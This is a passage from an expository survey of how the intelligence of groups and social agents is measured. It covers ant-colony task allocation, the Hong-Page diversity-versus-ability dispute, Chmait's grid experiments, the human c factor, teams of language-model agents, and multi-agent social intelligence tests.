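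Halmes wanted the agents to divide the problems among themselves without a manager, so he adapted a model of ant colonies. Each problem has a stimulus S, which rises when the group neglects it or does badly on it. Each agent has a threshold θ for each problem, and accepts the problem with probability S²/(S² + θ²). In the standard version, working on a problem lowers the agent's threshold for it. This kept the specialists on the right problem only half the time, no better than chance, because agents became more likely to repeat whatever they had been doing, even if they were bad at it. When Halmes also made the thresholds depend on the agent's record, the figure rose to about 70%.

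Four agents sorted themselves into their specialities better than two did. With two agents, a problem was often left unattended, and the agent that had just left it returned to meet the urgent need before finding out whether it was better at something else. The adapted model also coped when Halmes swapped the agents' specialities halfway through a run. He suggests including such changes in tests, since two groups might do equally well on fixed problems even if only one can reorganize.

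### A universal measure for groups

From this work Halmes derived a group version of Legg and Hutter's measure. He treats a whole set of simultaneous problems M as one environment:

$$\tilde\Upsilon=\sum_{M}2^{-K(M)}\,\bar\Phi(M)$$

Here K(M) is the complexity of the whole set, and Φ̄(M) is the group's average score on its problems. Problems within a set count equally because Halmes thought the group should discover for itself which problems are hard, and unequal weights would reveal this.

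The measure always requires the group to divide its work, whereas scoring one joint policy on one task may not. But the measure gives only the group's score, so finding the group's advantage would also require choosing and scoring a baseline.

Halmes himself doubted the weighting by complexity. A set that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much, so the easiest problems dominate. Very able agents may not be the best at easy problems. His example is a puzzle that shows a bus with no visible door and asks which way it is going. Most young children work out the answer from the missing door, but most adults don't.

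Halmes would have preferred to measure the average complexity of the environments in which a group does clearly better than chance. This would give hard problems enough weight, but an average over infinitely many environments also needs some weighting. He also assumed that the choice of reference machine made no difference, which Leike and Hutter's later results contradict.

### Building on one another's work

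Members of a group can combine what they know, rather than only vote on finished answers. In Carletti and colleagues' model, a task involves several topics, and an agent succeeds only if it knows enough about every one of them. A group uses its best-informed member on each topic. Suppose there are five topics and five members, and each member knows enough about any given topic with probability s. A single member then succeeds with probability s⁵, and the group succeeds with probability (1 − (1 − s)⁵)⁵.

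| s | One member | Group | Advantage over the average member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0003 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.853 | 0.822 |
| 0.95 | 0.774 | 1.000 (rounded) | 0.226 |

The advantage is greatest when the members know a moderate amount. This fits the general pattern that Carletti and colleagues found, in which better-informed members increase the advantage on hard tasks but reduce it on easy ones, where they hardly need the group. A group's advantage over its average member is a poor measure of its ability, since in this model the group that almost never fails has a much smaller advantage than the one that fails 15% of the time. The model assumes perfect communication, so a group can never do worse than its best member.

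Lu Hong and Scott Page made a much stronger claim in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). In their model, a problem is a finite set of solutions, each with a value between 0 and 1, and only the best has the value 1. A solver is a search heuristic, a rule that starts from one solution and either moves to a better one or stays put. A group works in relay. Any member who can improve on the current solution does so, until nobody can.

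For example, take four solutions a, b, c and d with values ¼, ½, ¾ and 1, and three solvers. Romaniega uses this example:

| Start | Solver 1 ends at | Solver 2 ends at | Solver 3 ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | a | b |
| b | b | c | b |
| c | d | c | c |
| d | d | d | d |
| Average value | 0.75 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 |

Solver 1 is the best, but it gets stuck at b. Solver 2 can move from b to c, and solver 1 can then reach d from there. Together they reach d from every start and score 1.

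The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- All solvers agree on the value of every solution, and no two solutions have the same value.
- No solver ever makes a solution worse, and running the same solver twice achieves nothing more than running it once.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every start.
- From every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool can move. Hong and Page call this diversity.
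- One solver has a higher average score than all the others.
- The pool contains unlimited copies of every solver.

Hong and Page then prove that, with probability one, there are group sizes N₁ and N such that N₁ solvers drawn at random from the pool outperform the N₁ best of another N drawn the same way. They present this as a case of diversity beating ability.

The proof follows easily from the assumptions. If the random group is large enough, it contains every kind of solver, so someone in it can improve any solution short of the best. Since there are only finitely many solutions, the group reaches the best one. If N is much larger still, the N₁ best solvers are all copies of the single best solver. Together they do no better than that solver alone, which is imperfect by assumption, so the random group outperforms them.

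### The dispute over diversity and ability

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), called Hong and Page's theorem trivial and showed that the original version was false because it allowed different solutions to have equal value. In her counterexample, solutions b and c are equally good. One solver moves from b to c and another from c to b, but nobody moves from either to the best solution, d. Someone can always move, as the diversity assumption requires, but the group does no better than its best member.

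Daniel Kuehn replied in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) that a simple tie-breaking rule would solve this, since a shopper who can't choose between an apple and an orange still reaches the till. Romaniega objects that breaking the tie selects b or c but still leaves nobody who can find d. A rule that ranks c above b for every solver rescues the theorem only by restoring the missing assumption. A solver that moves from c to b then makes things worse, so it no longer qualifies. Kuehn is right that the mistake can be repaired, but the repair works by guaranteeing that someone can always make progress.

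Romaniega found another gap. Two solvers can tie for best even if all solutions have different values and all starting points are equally likely, although Hong and Page say these conditions guarantee a single best solver. Suppose solutions a, b, c and d are worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.533 and 1. One solver moves only from c to d, and another moves only from a and b to c. Both score 0.65 on average. A group of the best solvers then includes both kinds and always reaches d, so no other group can do better.

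His most damaging objection is that the theorem doesn't cover Hong and Page's own example, in which an organization tests 1,000 applicants and must choose between the 20 with the highest scores and 20 picked at random. The applicants in the example are different people. In the theorem, the "20 highest scorers" would be 20 copies of one person, and the randomly drawn group would be large enough to contain every type of solver it needs, usually including that same person.

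The assumption about copies also determines the result of the comparison with equal resources. If the best solver could make progress by trying again, or if two copies could split the work, a large group of copies might do as well as the diverse group. Hong and Page assume that neither is possible. The same issue arose in Halmes's voting group, where the best member's extra attempts helped only if they contained new mistakes.

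Romaniega also proved a theorem with the opposite conclusion. In his version, the diverse group has many members who can improve almost any solution, but one of them makes one particular solution worse, and the group stops when one member undoes another's step. The group chosen for ability always reaches the best solution, while the diverse group sometimes gets stuck. Here too the assumptions determine the result, since they guarantee that the able group succeeds and build a flaw into the diverse group. Romaniega doesn't claim that his theorem applies to society, but it does show that a small change in the assumptions can reverse the result.

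Much of the defence concerns Hong and Page's computer simulations rather than the theorem. Daniel Singer defends them in *Diversity, not randomness, trumps ability* (2019), attributing the success of randomly chosen groups to their diversity rather than to the random choice. That may correctly explain the simulations, but they can support a claim only about problems and solvers like the ones simulated.

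The political theorist Hélène Landemore used the theorem to argue that democracies make better decisions by including everyone. The theorem doesn't support that argument, partly because a group that satisfies its assumptions always reaches unanimous agreement, but Landemore says that deliberation rarely does.

It remains true, more modestly, that a solver's value to a group depends on where the others get stuck. Solvers 2 and 3 in the table have the same average score, but adding solver 2 to solver 1 raises the score from 0.75 to 1, while adding solver 3 doesn't raise it at all. By average value, solvers 2 and 3 together also outperform solver 1, scoring 0.8125 to its 0.75, contrary to Romaniega's claim that no group without solver 1 can outperform it in this example. From a, solver 3 moves to b and solver 2 then moves to c, although the pair reaches d only by starting there. Two weaker solvers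 can therefore beat the best one without its help, and nothing in their individual scores indicates that they will.

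## Whether group ability is general across tasks

A group version of universal intelligence always produces a number, but the number may not predict anything. Suppose one group scores 0.5 on each of ten equally weighted tasks, and another scores 1 on five of them and 0 on the other five. Both average 0.5, but that average is a good forecast of only the first group's score on an eleventh task.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the rest, and psychologists since Charles Spearman in 1904 have attributed this to a general factor, which they call g. A theory of general intelligence extends fully to groups only if groups show the same pattern, meaning that a group that beats another on some tasks usually beats it on others too.

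We can write the score of group g on task t as a sum of three parts:

$$s_{gt}=a_g+e_t+f_{gt}$$

Here a is the group's general ability, e is how easy the task is, and f is how well this group suits this task. If groups differ mainly in a, one number describes each of them well, but if they differ mainly in f, their ranking changes from task to task.

### A test for any system

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, tried to turn Legg and Hutter's measure into a test that an examiner could give to any system, biological or artificial, fast or slow. They note that the examinee can also be a group, society, colony or swarm.

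The test uses a finite sample of environments and averages the rewards instead of summing them. It replaces K with a computable measure of complexity that includes running time. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and the environments must be balanced, meaning an agent acting at random scores zero in the long run. The agent's actions must also keep affecting its rewards, so an early mistake can't trap it for the rest of the test.

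The examiner starts with an environment of complexity 1 and gives the agent a microsecond to play with it. After each environment, the time allowed grows by half, and the complexity level ξ changes with the average reward r:

$$\xi \leftarrow \xi+\tfrac12\,\xi r$$

An agent at level 10 that averages 0.4 moves up to level 12, and one that averages −0.4 drops to level 8. The test never repeats an environment, and the final score is the average reward over all of them. It is called an "anytime" test because the examiner can stop at any moment and still have an estimate. An agent could fail on purpose to get back to easier environments, but a large drop in level requires large negative rewards, which lower its score.

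A group's speed affects its score. The test allows at most one second for each of the first 35 environments, which together take about three seconds. A committee that needs more than a second to act scores zero on all 35, and those zeros stay in its average, although they matter less the longer the test continues. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also give a version that counts actions instead of time, which seems fairer to groups that deliberate, but testing a slow group this way could take a very long time.

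One of their example environments is a grid of nine by nine cells with joined edges, so that an agent leaving on the left comes back on the right. Two objects called Good and Evil move around it in repeating patterns. The agent's reward depends on its distance from each:

$$r=\frac{1}{d(\text{Good})+1}-\frac{1}{d(\text{Evil})+1}$$

An agent on the same cell as Good, with Evil five cells away, earns 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. To do well, the agent has to find Good, work out how Good moves and follow it. In a more general version, the cells can form any network and the objects can follow any program. Researchers call this family the Lambda environments.

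*The anYnt Project Intelligence Test* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) describes an effort to build a working intelligence test for people, animals and machines, with a suitable interface for each. Tech Wire Asia's *Keeping tabs on Skynet* reported that, in early trials, people did not clearly outperform Q-learning, a simple program that learns from its rewards how good each action is in each situation. Since people can do much that Q-learning can't, the prototype probably measured something much narrower than general intelligence.

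### Ten agents on a grid

Chmait, Dowe and colleagues (2016), in *Factors of Collective Intelligence*, used a version of the grid to test groups of programs. They assumed only that it measured the ability to search and recognise patterns, not general intelligence. Each agent sees its own cell and the eight around it, including the rewards there. It earns 1 on Good's cell and 0.5 on a cell next to it, and loses the same amounts on and next to Evil's. Any number of agents can share a cell, so they never have to compete for Good.

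The group's score is the average reward per agent per step. If n agents play for T steps and agent j earns r at step i, the score is

$$\frac{1}{nT}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{T} r_{ij}$$

Subtracting an isolated agent's score from the group's gives the group advantage over the average member. This differs from scoring a team with a shared goal, because if one agent in ten finds Good and the other nine earn nothing, the group's score is only a tenth of that agent's reward.

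Most of the agents were local searchers, which move to whichever neighbouring cell has the highest reward and move at random if all are equal. Chmait and colleagues organised them in four ways:

- **Marking:** each agent adds artificial rewards to the cells around it, which guide the others but don't count towards the score.
- **Auction:** the agent that sees the highest reward chooses a cell for everyone to approach.
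- **Imitation:** the agents follow an extra agent, the oracle, whenever it is close enough to see. The oracle knows Good's future movements, and its own rewards don't count.
- **Pooling:** the agents share all their observations, and each then chooses its best action.

They also tested Q-learning and a similar learning method called Sarsa. The learners practised before each episode, and those in a group shared one table of what they had learned. The scores below are for isolated agents and groups of ten, averaged over 1,000 episodes of 50 steps. Chmait and colleagues give each environment's uncertainty in bits, and the grid sizes here follow from their formula.

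| | 10 × 10 grid | 20 × 20 grid | 30 × 30 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local searcher alone | 0.337 | 0.094 | 0.042 |
| Marking group | 0.403 | 0.143 | 0.058 |
| Auction group | 0.374 | 0.214 | 0.144 |
| Imitation group | 0.573 | 0.167 | 0.073 |
| Pooling group | 0.383 | 0.312 | 0.211 |
| Sarsa agent alone | 0.271 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Sarsa group | 0.451 | 0.101 | 0.035 |
| Q-learning agent alone | 0.252 | 0.048 | 0.021 |
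| Q-learning group | 0.403 | 0.087 | 0.031 |
| Oracle | 0.821 | 0.762 | 0.706 |

On every grid, each group did better than the same kind of agent alone, and the isolated agents ranked in the same order, with the oracle first, then the local searcher, Sarsa and Q-learning.

A group's rank on the smallest grid was a poor guide to its rank on the largest, even though the tasks differed only in grid size. Imitation was the best method on the smallest grid, and pooling was the best on the largest, where it scored nearly three times as high as imitation. The rank correlation between the groups' scores on these two grids is about −0.5, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. Six groups are too few for the exact figure to be reliable.

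The likely reason is that imitators rarely meet the oracle on a large grid, while pooling lets ten agents search for Good together. Chmait and colleagues conclude that relying on an expert doesn't guarantee the best result, and they see some agreement with Hong and Page's claim that diversity can beat ability. The support for that claim is weak, because the imitators probably did badly from failing to find the oracle. They did better when they had more time to look, and on the 20 × 20 grid they overtook the auction group after about 300 steps.

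The size of the gain from cooperation also depends on the measure. The pooling group's score is 1.1 times an isolated searcher's on the smallest grid and 5.0 times on the largest, so pooling appears to help more as the grid grows. But the difference between the scores is 0.05 on the smallest grid, 0.22 on the middle one and 0.17 on the largest. For the learners, the ratio peaked at about 2 on a 15 × 15 grid, where the task was hard for one agent but manageable for ten. The advantage in Carletti and colleagues' model also peaked when the members were moderately well prepared.

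### Size, structure and difficulty

On a grid of about 22 × 22 cells, Chmait and colleagues varied the number of agents from 5 to 70. The marking and auction groups improved as they grew, mostly with the first few additions. The imitation group hardly changed, because more followers don't make the oracle better. The imitation group beat the auction group when each had five agents, but did worse when each had ten or more.

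They also varied the group's structure on the 20 × 20 grid. Pooling among all members worked best, but it needs n(n − 1)/2 connections for n agents, or 190 for 20 agents and 2,415 for 70. Splitting the agents into four separate pools worked nearly as well in large groups. When one agent controlled all the others and ignored what they saw, the agents did no better than isolated ones.

In a hierarchy, each agent received information from those below it. The agents at the top did well, but the average score was low. About half the agents in such a hierarchy are at the bottom and receive no information, and the average counts each of them as much as the leader. A company that only needs good decisions from its head office might rate the same structure highly, so the ranking of structures depends partly on the scoring rule.

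To separate searching from recognising patterns, Chmait and colleagues started all the agents next to Good and varied how complex its movements were. Every kind of agent did worse on the more complex patterns. Groups of learners still outperformed isolated learners, but groups of local searchers did no better than a local searcher alone. Cooperation had greatly helped these local searchers when they had to find Good, but it stopped helping when they started next to it, even though the group members and their ways of communicating were the same.

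Chmait (2017), in *Understanding Collective Intelligence in Agent-Based Systems*, tested whether a group gains more when its members see farther or when they communicate farther. He put 20 local search agents on a grid of about 50 × 50 cells for 200 steps and varied both ranges between 0.04 and 10.84 bits on his scale. When the agents communicated by marking cells, seeing farther steadily raised their scores, but communicating farther sometimes lowered them. With vision set at 0.76 bits, the group scored 0.172 with almost no communication, 0.322 with 2.38 bits and 0.152 with the maximum. At the maximum, each agent marks so many cells that the marks probably no longer show the others where to search. With vision at its maximum, the group scored about 0.447 at every communication range.

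Chmait calls intelligence test scores "an unreliable predictor" of performance at other levels of difficulty. He therefore built a separate model that predicts accuracy from task complexity, using item response functions like those Halmes borrowed from psychometrics.

### The c factor in human groups

Human groups provide the best-known evidence for a general group ability. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues tested 699 people in groups of two to five. The tasks included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. In the first of two studies, the average correlation between tasks was 0.28, and one statistical factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. Woolley and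 colleagues named this factor c, by analogy with g.

A figure like 43% is easy to misread. If k tasks all correlate with one another at r, the largest factor accounts for this share of the variation:

$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

If five tasks all correlate with one another at 0.28, the first factor explains 42% of the variance. But it would still explain 20% if the tasks were completely unrelated, and somewhat more in a small sample because of chance. So 43% is evidence of a common factor, but a weaker one than readers might assume from the figure alone.

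Woolley and colleagues also found that c predicted how well groups did on a further task. In the first study, it correlated 0.52 with how well they played checkers against a computer. c was only weakly related to the average intelligence of a group's members and to the intelligence of its highest-scoring member. Groups scored higher on c if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, if they took turns speaking more equally, and if they included more women. c looked like an ability of the group itself, which one couldn't find by testing its members separately.

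Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson disputed the factor in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (2017). They re-examined the data from Woolley and colleagues and from later studies, and argued that a single factor explained little of the performance on many tasks. They also argued that groups that don't try could create the appearance of a general ability. Suppose performance on different tasks is unrelated among groups that make an effort, but one group in ten makes none and scores two standard deviations lower on every task. The correlation between any two tasks would then be about 0.26, nearly as high as the 0.28 that Woolley and colleagues found. Low effort in a few groups can therefore produce a modest correlation, although this calculation doesn't show that it did so in their data.

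Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta accepted that a general factor exists but attributed it to the intelligence of a group's individual members. In *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017), they reported three studies with 312 people in which individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. When they combined two of the studies in a statistical model that allowed for measurement error, individual intelligence accounted for all of the differences in the general factor. Neither turn-taking nor the number of women had the effect that Woolley and colleagues had reported.

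If Bates and Gupta are right, a group's score on some tasks predicts its score on others, but only because the same able people work on all of them. The group's score is then general, though its advantage over its members need not be. Suppose a group's score on each task is its average member's score plus the effect of cooperation. The members' ability could make the group's scores consistent across tasks even if cooperation helped with brainstorming and hindered typing.

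The largest analysis supports the original finding. *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (2021), by Christoph Riedl, Young Ji Kim and colleagues, combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found a robust general factor, which also predicted performance on tasks outside the original set. How members worked together predicted a group's score on this factor better than their individual skill did. Groups with more women again did better, which the paper attributes to the members' social perceptiveness. Woolley was among the researchers, so this is not an independent replication. But the sample is much larger than the critics' samples, which makes it harder to believe that a few careless groups explain the result.

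The evidence that human groups have some general factor therefore seems fairly good. Its cause is much less certain, because Bates and Gupta's results conflict with those of Riedl and colleagues on how much the members' own ability matters.

### Teams of language models

Researchers can put the same language models into several differently organised teams, which is hard to do with people. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. In independent teams, the agents work alone and a program joins their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. Centralized teams have a coordinator who assigns the work and checks it. In decentralized teams, all the agents discuss the problem together. Hybrid teams have a coordinator and some direct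 discussion between agents.

The table gives average success rates on four of the task sets. The figures for independent teams are calculated from the percentage changes that Kim and colleagues report.

| Task set | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | 0.548 | 0.631 | 0.609 |
| Web research | 0.318 | 0.207 | 0.319 | 0.347 |
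| Office work | 0.629 | 0.560 | 0.621 | 0.664 |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | 0.568 | 0.170 | 0.282 | 0.332 |

Centralized teams did 81% better than the single agent in financial analysis but 50% worse in the planning tasks, where agents craft objects in the video game *Minecraft*. Hybrid teams followed a similar pattern, doing 73% better in financial analysis and 39% worse in planning. On software repairs, every kind of team did 2% to 15% worse than the single agent. On tasks that involved typing commands into a computer, independent teams did 2% better and centralized teams 19% worse. These last two results are less certain because each combination of model and team attempted only 20 problems.

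Judging from the records of the agents' work, the results may differ so much because some tasks are easier to divide usefully than others. To craft a wall from diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone on the crafting grid and made the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the wall. The recipe took only a moment to look up and every agent could see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do. In financial analysis, a single agent had to search news reports and company filings one after another, while a team could investigate them in parallel.

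The sixteen scores in the table show no sign that any one way of organising the agents is generally better, though four task sets are too few to rule it out. Subtracting each task set's average from its scores leaves only the differences between the four arrangements. The arrangements' averages across the task sets account for about 21% of the remaining variation. With four task sets, we would expect 25% if an arrangement's effects on different task sets were unrelated.

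Kim and colleagues intended to compare teams with a single agent that had equal resources. They limited the number of reasoning rounds and gave the single agent a higher limit to make up for the team having more agents. Actual use could still differ, and by their own measure of overhead, the teams exceeded the single agent by 58% to 515%. This extra work makes the teams' losses more striking, but it may also explain some of their gains.

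They also report that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time. This is hard to separate from the effect of task structure, because the planning tasks are sequential and above that threshold, while financial analysis is easy to divide and below it. The threshold alone can't explain the pattern, since the best team gained only 9% in web research, which is also below the threshold, and a decentralized team gained 6% in office work, where the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time.

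Kim and colleagues built a statistical model from such properties of the tasks and teams. It picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations but explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Predicting which team suits a task is apparently easier than predicting how well that team will do. All nine language models date from 2025 or earlier. Kim and colleagues found that arrangements ranked similarly with newer models, but if the threshold is real, stronger models will make teams unnecessary for more tasks.

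*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that larger teams building applications processed more text in total, although the amount per agent was lowest with about eight agents. The per-agent amount measures efficiency, so the team with the lowest amount may not produce the best application.

### Able members and suitable organisation

The human and machine studies mostly varied different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. In the human studies, groups with different members organised themselves however they liked. In the experiments with programs, researchers often kept the members the same and changed how they worked together. Able members help on most tasks, while a coordinator, a shared pool of observations or a division of labour helps on some tasks and does harm on others.

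Kim and colleagues found that more capable models had higher average scores, whether they worked alone or in any kind of team. A comparison of all 260 configurations would therefore probably show a general factor, and much of it would reflect the models' ability, as Bates and Gupta found with people. But among teams made of the same model, the best one changed with the task.

On this evidence, group scores generalise across tasks mainly to the extent that members' abilities do. Members' skill at working with others may also contribute, if Riedl and colleagues are right. The gain from a particular way of organising the group depends on the structure of the task. To separate the effects of members and organisation in human groups, researchers would need to have the same people work together in several fixed ways, on tasks that differ in how easily a group can divide them.

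The weights in a universal score for groups can therefore favour one kind of organisation over another without the score showing it. Imitation scores 0.19 higher than pooling on Chmait's smallest grid and 0.14 lower on the largest. If these were the only two environments, imitation would have the higher total when the small grid had more than 42% of the weight, and pooling would when it had less. Legg and Hutter's formula weights each grid according to its complexity, which depends on the reference machine.

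## Social intelligence: doing well among other agents

Legg and Hutter's formula treats other agents as part of the environment, and it gives almost no weight to environments that contain capable agents. An agent's dealings with capable agents therefore have little effect on its score.

In *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) object that weighting environments by the length of their programs makes social ones very rare. A program that describes an inhabited world has to describe the inhabitants as well as the place. If the inhabitants take 100 more bits, the world gets about 10⁻³⁰ of the weight it would have without them, so an examiner who drew environments at random with these weights would hardly ever draw a social one. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say testing agents this way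 might be like evaluating them for Mars.

They assert this rather than prove it, and some strong opponents, such as the perfect chess player, take few bits to describe, while a club player like Vera, with all her habits and blind spots, takes many. The formula therefore gives more weight to playing against a perfect player than to playing against people, but very little to either. The objection also depends on the reference machine, since one with capable agents built in would make social environments common. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept this but think finding such a machine would amount to defining the right distribution of environments directly.

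A test without other agents may miss much of what sets people apart. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues cite a study in which children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems of space, quantity and causality, but the children did better on social problems. This limitation may also help explain why people did not clearly outperform Q-learning in the early anYnt trials.

Deliberately adding other agents makes measurement circular. The difficulty of a chess game depends on how well the opponent plays, so an examiner needs to know the opponent's ability before using the game to measure anyone else's. Picking opponents at random would let the examiner compare two players who had faced the same ones, but it wouldn't give a general scale.

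### The Darwin-Wallace distribution

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues try to turn the circle into a recursion, in which agents that do well among simple agents become the company for the next round. They call the result the Darwin-Wallace distribution, after the two naturalists who proposed natural selection. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, describe it in generations, which work roughly like this:

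1. Draw an environment μ with probability 2 to the minus K(μ). It has room for several agents and treats them all alike, so none of them benefits from having a better body.
2. Draw the agents in the same way, so that those with short programs are the most likely.
3. Let the agents interact, and keep track of each one's average reward R, which lies between −1 and 1.
4. After each step, remove each agent with a probability that is higher for those with lower rewards, and replace it with a newly drawn agent.
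5. Occasionally replace the environment too, but keep the agents.
6. Work out how likely each kind of agent now is to be in the population, and use these probabilities to draw agents in the next generation.

Replacing the environment prevents agents from succeeding just because they suit one particular place. The process has no reproduction, inheritance or mutation, so it resembles evolution only in that successful agents become more common.

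Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest this probability of removal at each step:

$$d(R)=\frac{\delta(1-R)}{2}+\varepsilon$$

If the small constants δ and ε are 0.1 and 0.01, an agent that averages 0.8 has a 2% chance of removal at each step and survives for about 50 steps. An agent that averages −0.8 has a 10% chance and survives for about 10. Suppose the better agent's program is ten bits longer, which makes it 1,024 times rarer at first. Because it survives five times as long, it is only about 205 times rarer by the end of a long first generation. Each further generation improves its odds by a factor of five, and after five generations it outnumbers the worse agent by about three to one.

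This calculation assumes that both agents' average rewards stay constant, although in a real social environment they would change with the population. The generations matter because if the replacements always came from the original distribution, which the 2011 version also allows, the better agent would remain about 205 times rarer however long the process ran.

The distribution is uncomputable because it uses K. It is also a family of distributions, since someone has to choose the number of agents, the number of generations and the rules for removal. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore suggest approximating it with a series of tests. An examiner would start with existing programs, keep those that scored best, add new ones and use this population in the next test. The tests wouldn't depend on human language and could in principle keep getting harder after the agents surpassed people.

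### A definition that leaves the company open

*Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) defines social intelligence as an agent's expected performance in a set of environments that contain other agents. The definition works with any choice of those other agents. Under this definition, an agent that is generous and outgoing but performs badly is sociable but not socially intelligent.

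Each environment has a number of positions for agents to fill. Positions that always receive the same reward as one another form a team. Noughts and crosses has two teams of one, for example, and a robot football match might have two teams of five. The agents who fill the other positions are the line-up. The social intelligence of an agent π is then

$$\Upsilon_{\text{soc}}(\pi)=\sum_{\mu} w(\mu)\sum_{i} w(i,\mu)\sum_{l} w(l)\,R_i(\mu,l,\pi)$$

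where R is the average reward that π can expect in environment μ when it takes position i and the line-up l fills the rest. The three weights w say how much each environment, position and line-up counts.

Suppose Vera plays two games that count equally. In the first she plays against another person, and in the second the two of them consult as a team against a fixed chess program. If the other person is an expert, the first game is harder for her and the second is easier. She scores −0.4 against an expert and 0.6 with an expert as her partner. She scores 0.8 against a beginner and 0 with a beginner as her partner. Her social intelligence is then 0.1 if all her companions are experts, 0.4 if they are all beginners, and 0.25 if she meets both equally often.

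Even in the second game, the score measures Vera rather than the team. She benefits from having a good partner, but every candidate plays with the same partners, so differences between their scores come from the candidates themselves.

If every environment has only one position, there is no line-up to choose and the definition measures ordinary general intelligence. With Legg and Hutter's weights, it is then nearly the same as universal intelligence, but uses average rather than total rewards.

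### What makes a test social

An environment can contain several agents without being social. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo imagine two agents in separate, identical mazes. An examiner could give each agent the average of their rewards, or adjust the rewards so that one agent's gain is the other's loss. This would link their scores, but neither agent would have any reason to take an interest in the other, or even know it was there.

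They therefore propose several properties for judging a test:

- Action dependency is how often an agent behaves differently when the line-up changes.
- Reward dependency is how often its average reward changes with the line-up. A separate measure, the correlation between the rewards in different positions, shows whether the agents are competing or cooperating.
- Anticipation is how much an agent benefits from having other agents around whose behaviour it can predict. For an opponent, it is half the difference between the agent's reward against that opponent and its reward against one that acts at random. For teammates, a similar formula compares the pair's rewards when they play together with their rewards when each has a random partner.
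- Discrimination is how often two different agents get different scores with the same line-up.

They applied these to two standard games. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects each choose whether to blame the other. On their scale, both get ⅓ if neither blames the other, and −⅓ if both do. If only one does, that suspect gets 1 and the other gets −1. Both games last many rounds, and the players can see each other's earlier choices.

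The table gives the range of values each property can take, depending on which agents take part.

| Property | Matching pennies | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Action dependency | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Reward dependency | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Correlation between the players' rewards | −1 | −1 to 1 |
| Anticipation of an opponent | −½ to ½ | −⅔ to ⅔ |
| Anticipation of a teammate | Undefined | Undefined |
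| Discrimination | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The ranges are wide because a bad choice of opponents can make either game useless as a test. If all the possible opponents behave identically, for example, nobody's actions or rewards can depend on which one they meet. A good choice helps more in the prisoner's dilemma. Any player there averages at least ⅓ against a partner who never blames and at most −⅓ against one who always blames, so in a test with just these two partners, every player's reward depends on which one they meet.

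No choice of opponents can guarantee this in matching pennies, because a player who chooses at random averages 0 against everyone. Everyone also averages 0 against a random player, so a test with only random opponents can't distinguish strong players from weak ones.

The measure of anticipation is less convincing. Suppose a player wins when the coins match, and both the player and the opponent always show heads. The player scores 1 against this opponent and 0 against a random one, so the benefit of anticipation is ½, the highest possible value, even though the player hasn't predicted anything. The formula measures how much better an agent does against a particular opponent than against a random one, whether or not the agent gained by modelling the opponent's reasoning. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo do call the measure a simplified approach.

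They conclude that neither game is a valid test of social intelligence on its own. Matching pennies involves only competition, and a program built just for this game may beat people. The prisoner's dilemma allows some cooperation, but it has no teams, and even a very intelligent player scores badly with a partner who always blames the other player.

More elaborate games have other faults. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo also looked at Pac-Man, robot football and a game in which three predators chase one prey. In Pac-Man and the chasing game, hunters who are skilled enough always catch their target, so the games can't measure ability above that level. Robot football can challenge players of any level, but it also tests whether they can predict where the ball will go. They suggest that a better test would have at least two teams with at least two members each, and would let agents influence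 one another's actions as well as rewards.

### Three learning programs in company

Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo tested how simple learning programs perform when other agents join them. They used a nine-cell version of the Lambda environments, in which two agents called Good and Evil leave trails of positive and negative rewards that fade with time. Agents that share a cell split its reward.

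Three of the six agents were learners: Q-learning, Sarsa and QV-learning, a variant that separately estimates how good each situation is. The others were an oracle that was given Good's next move, a follower that moved to Good whenever Good was next to it, and an agent that moved at random. Each setting used 100 environments.

| Setting | Average rewards |
|---|---|
| Each agent alone | Follower slightly above 0.5, learners close to it after 10,000 steps, random agent 0 |
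| All six competing | Learners about as bad as the random agent, which fell below 0 |
| Three learners and the random agent competing | Learners below 0.02 after 10,000 steps |
| Three learners competing | Q-learning and Sarsa close to 0.2 and QV-learning around 0.1 after 100,000 steps |

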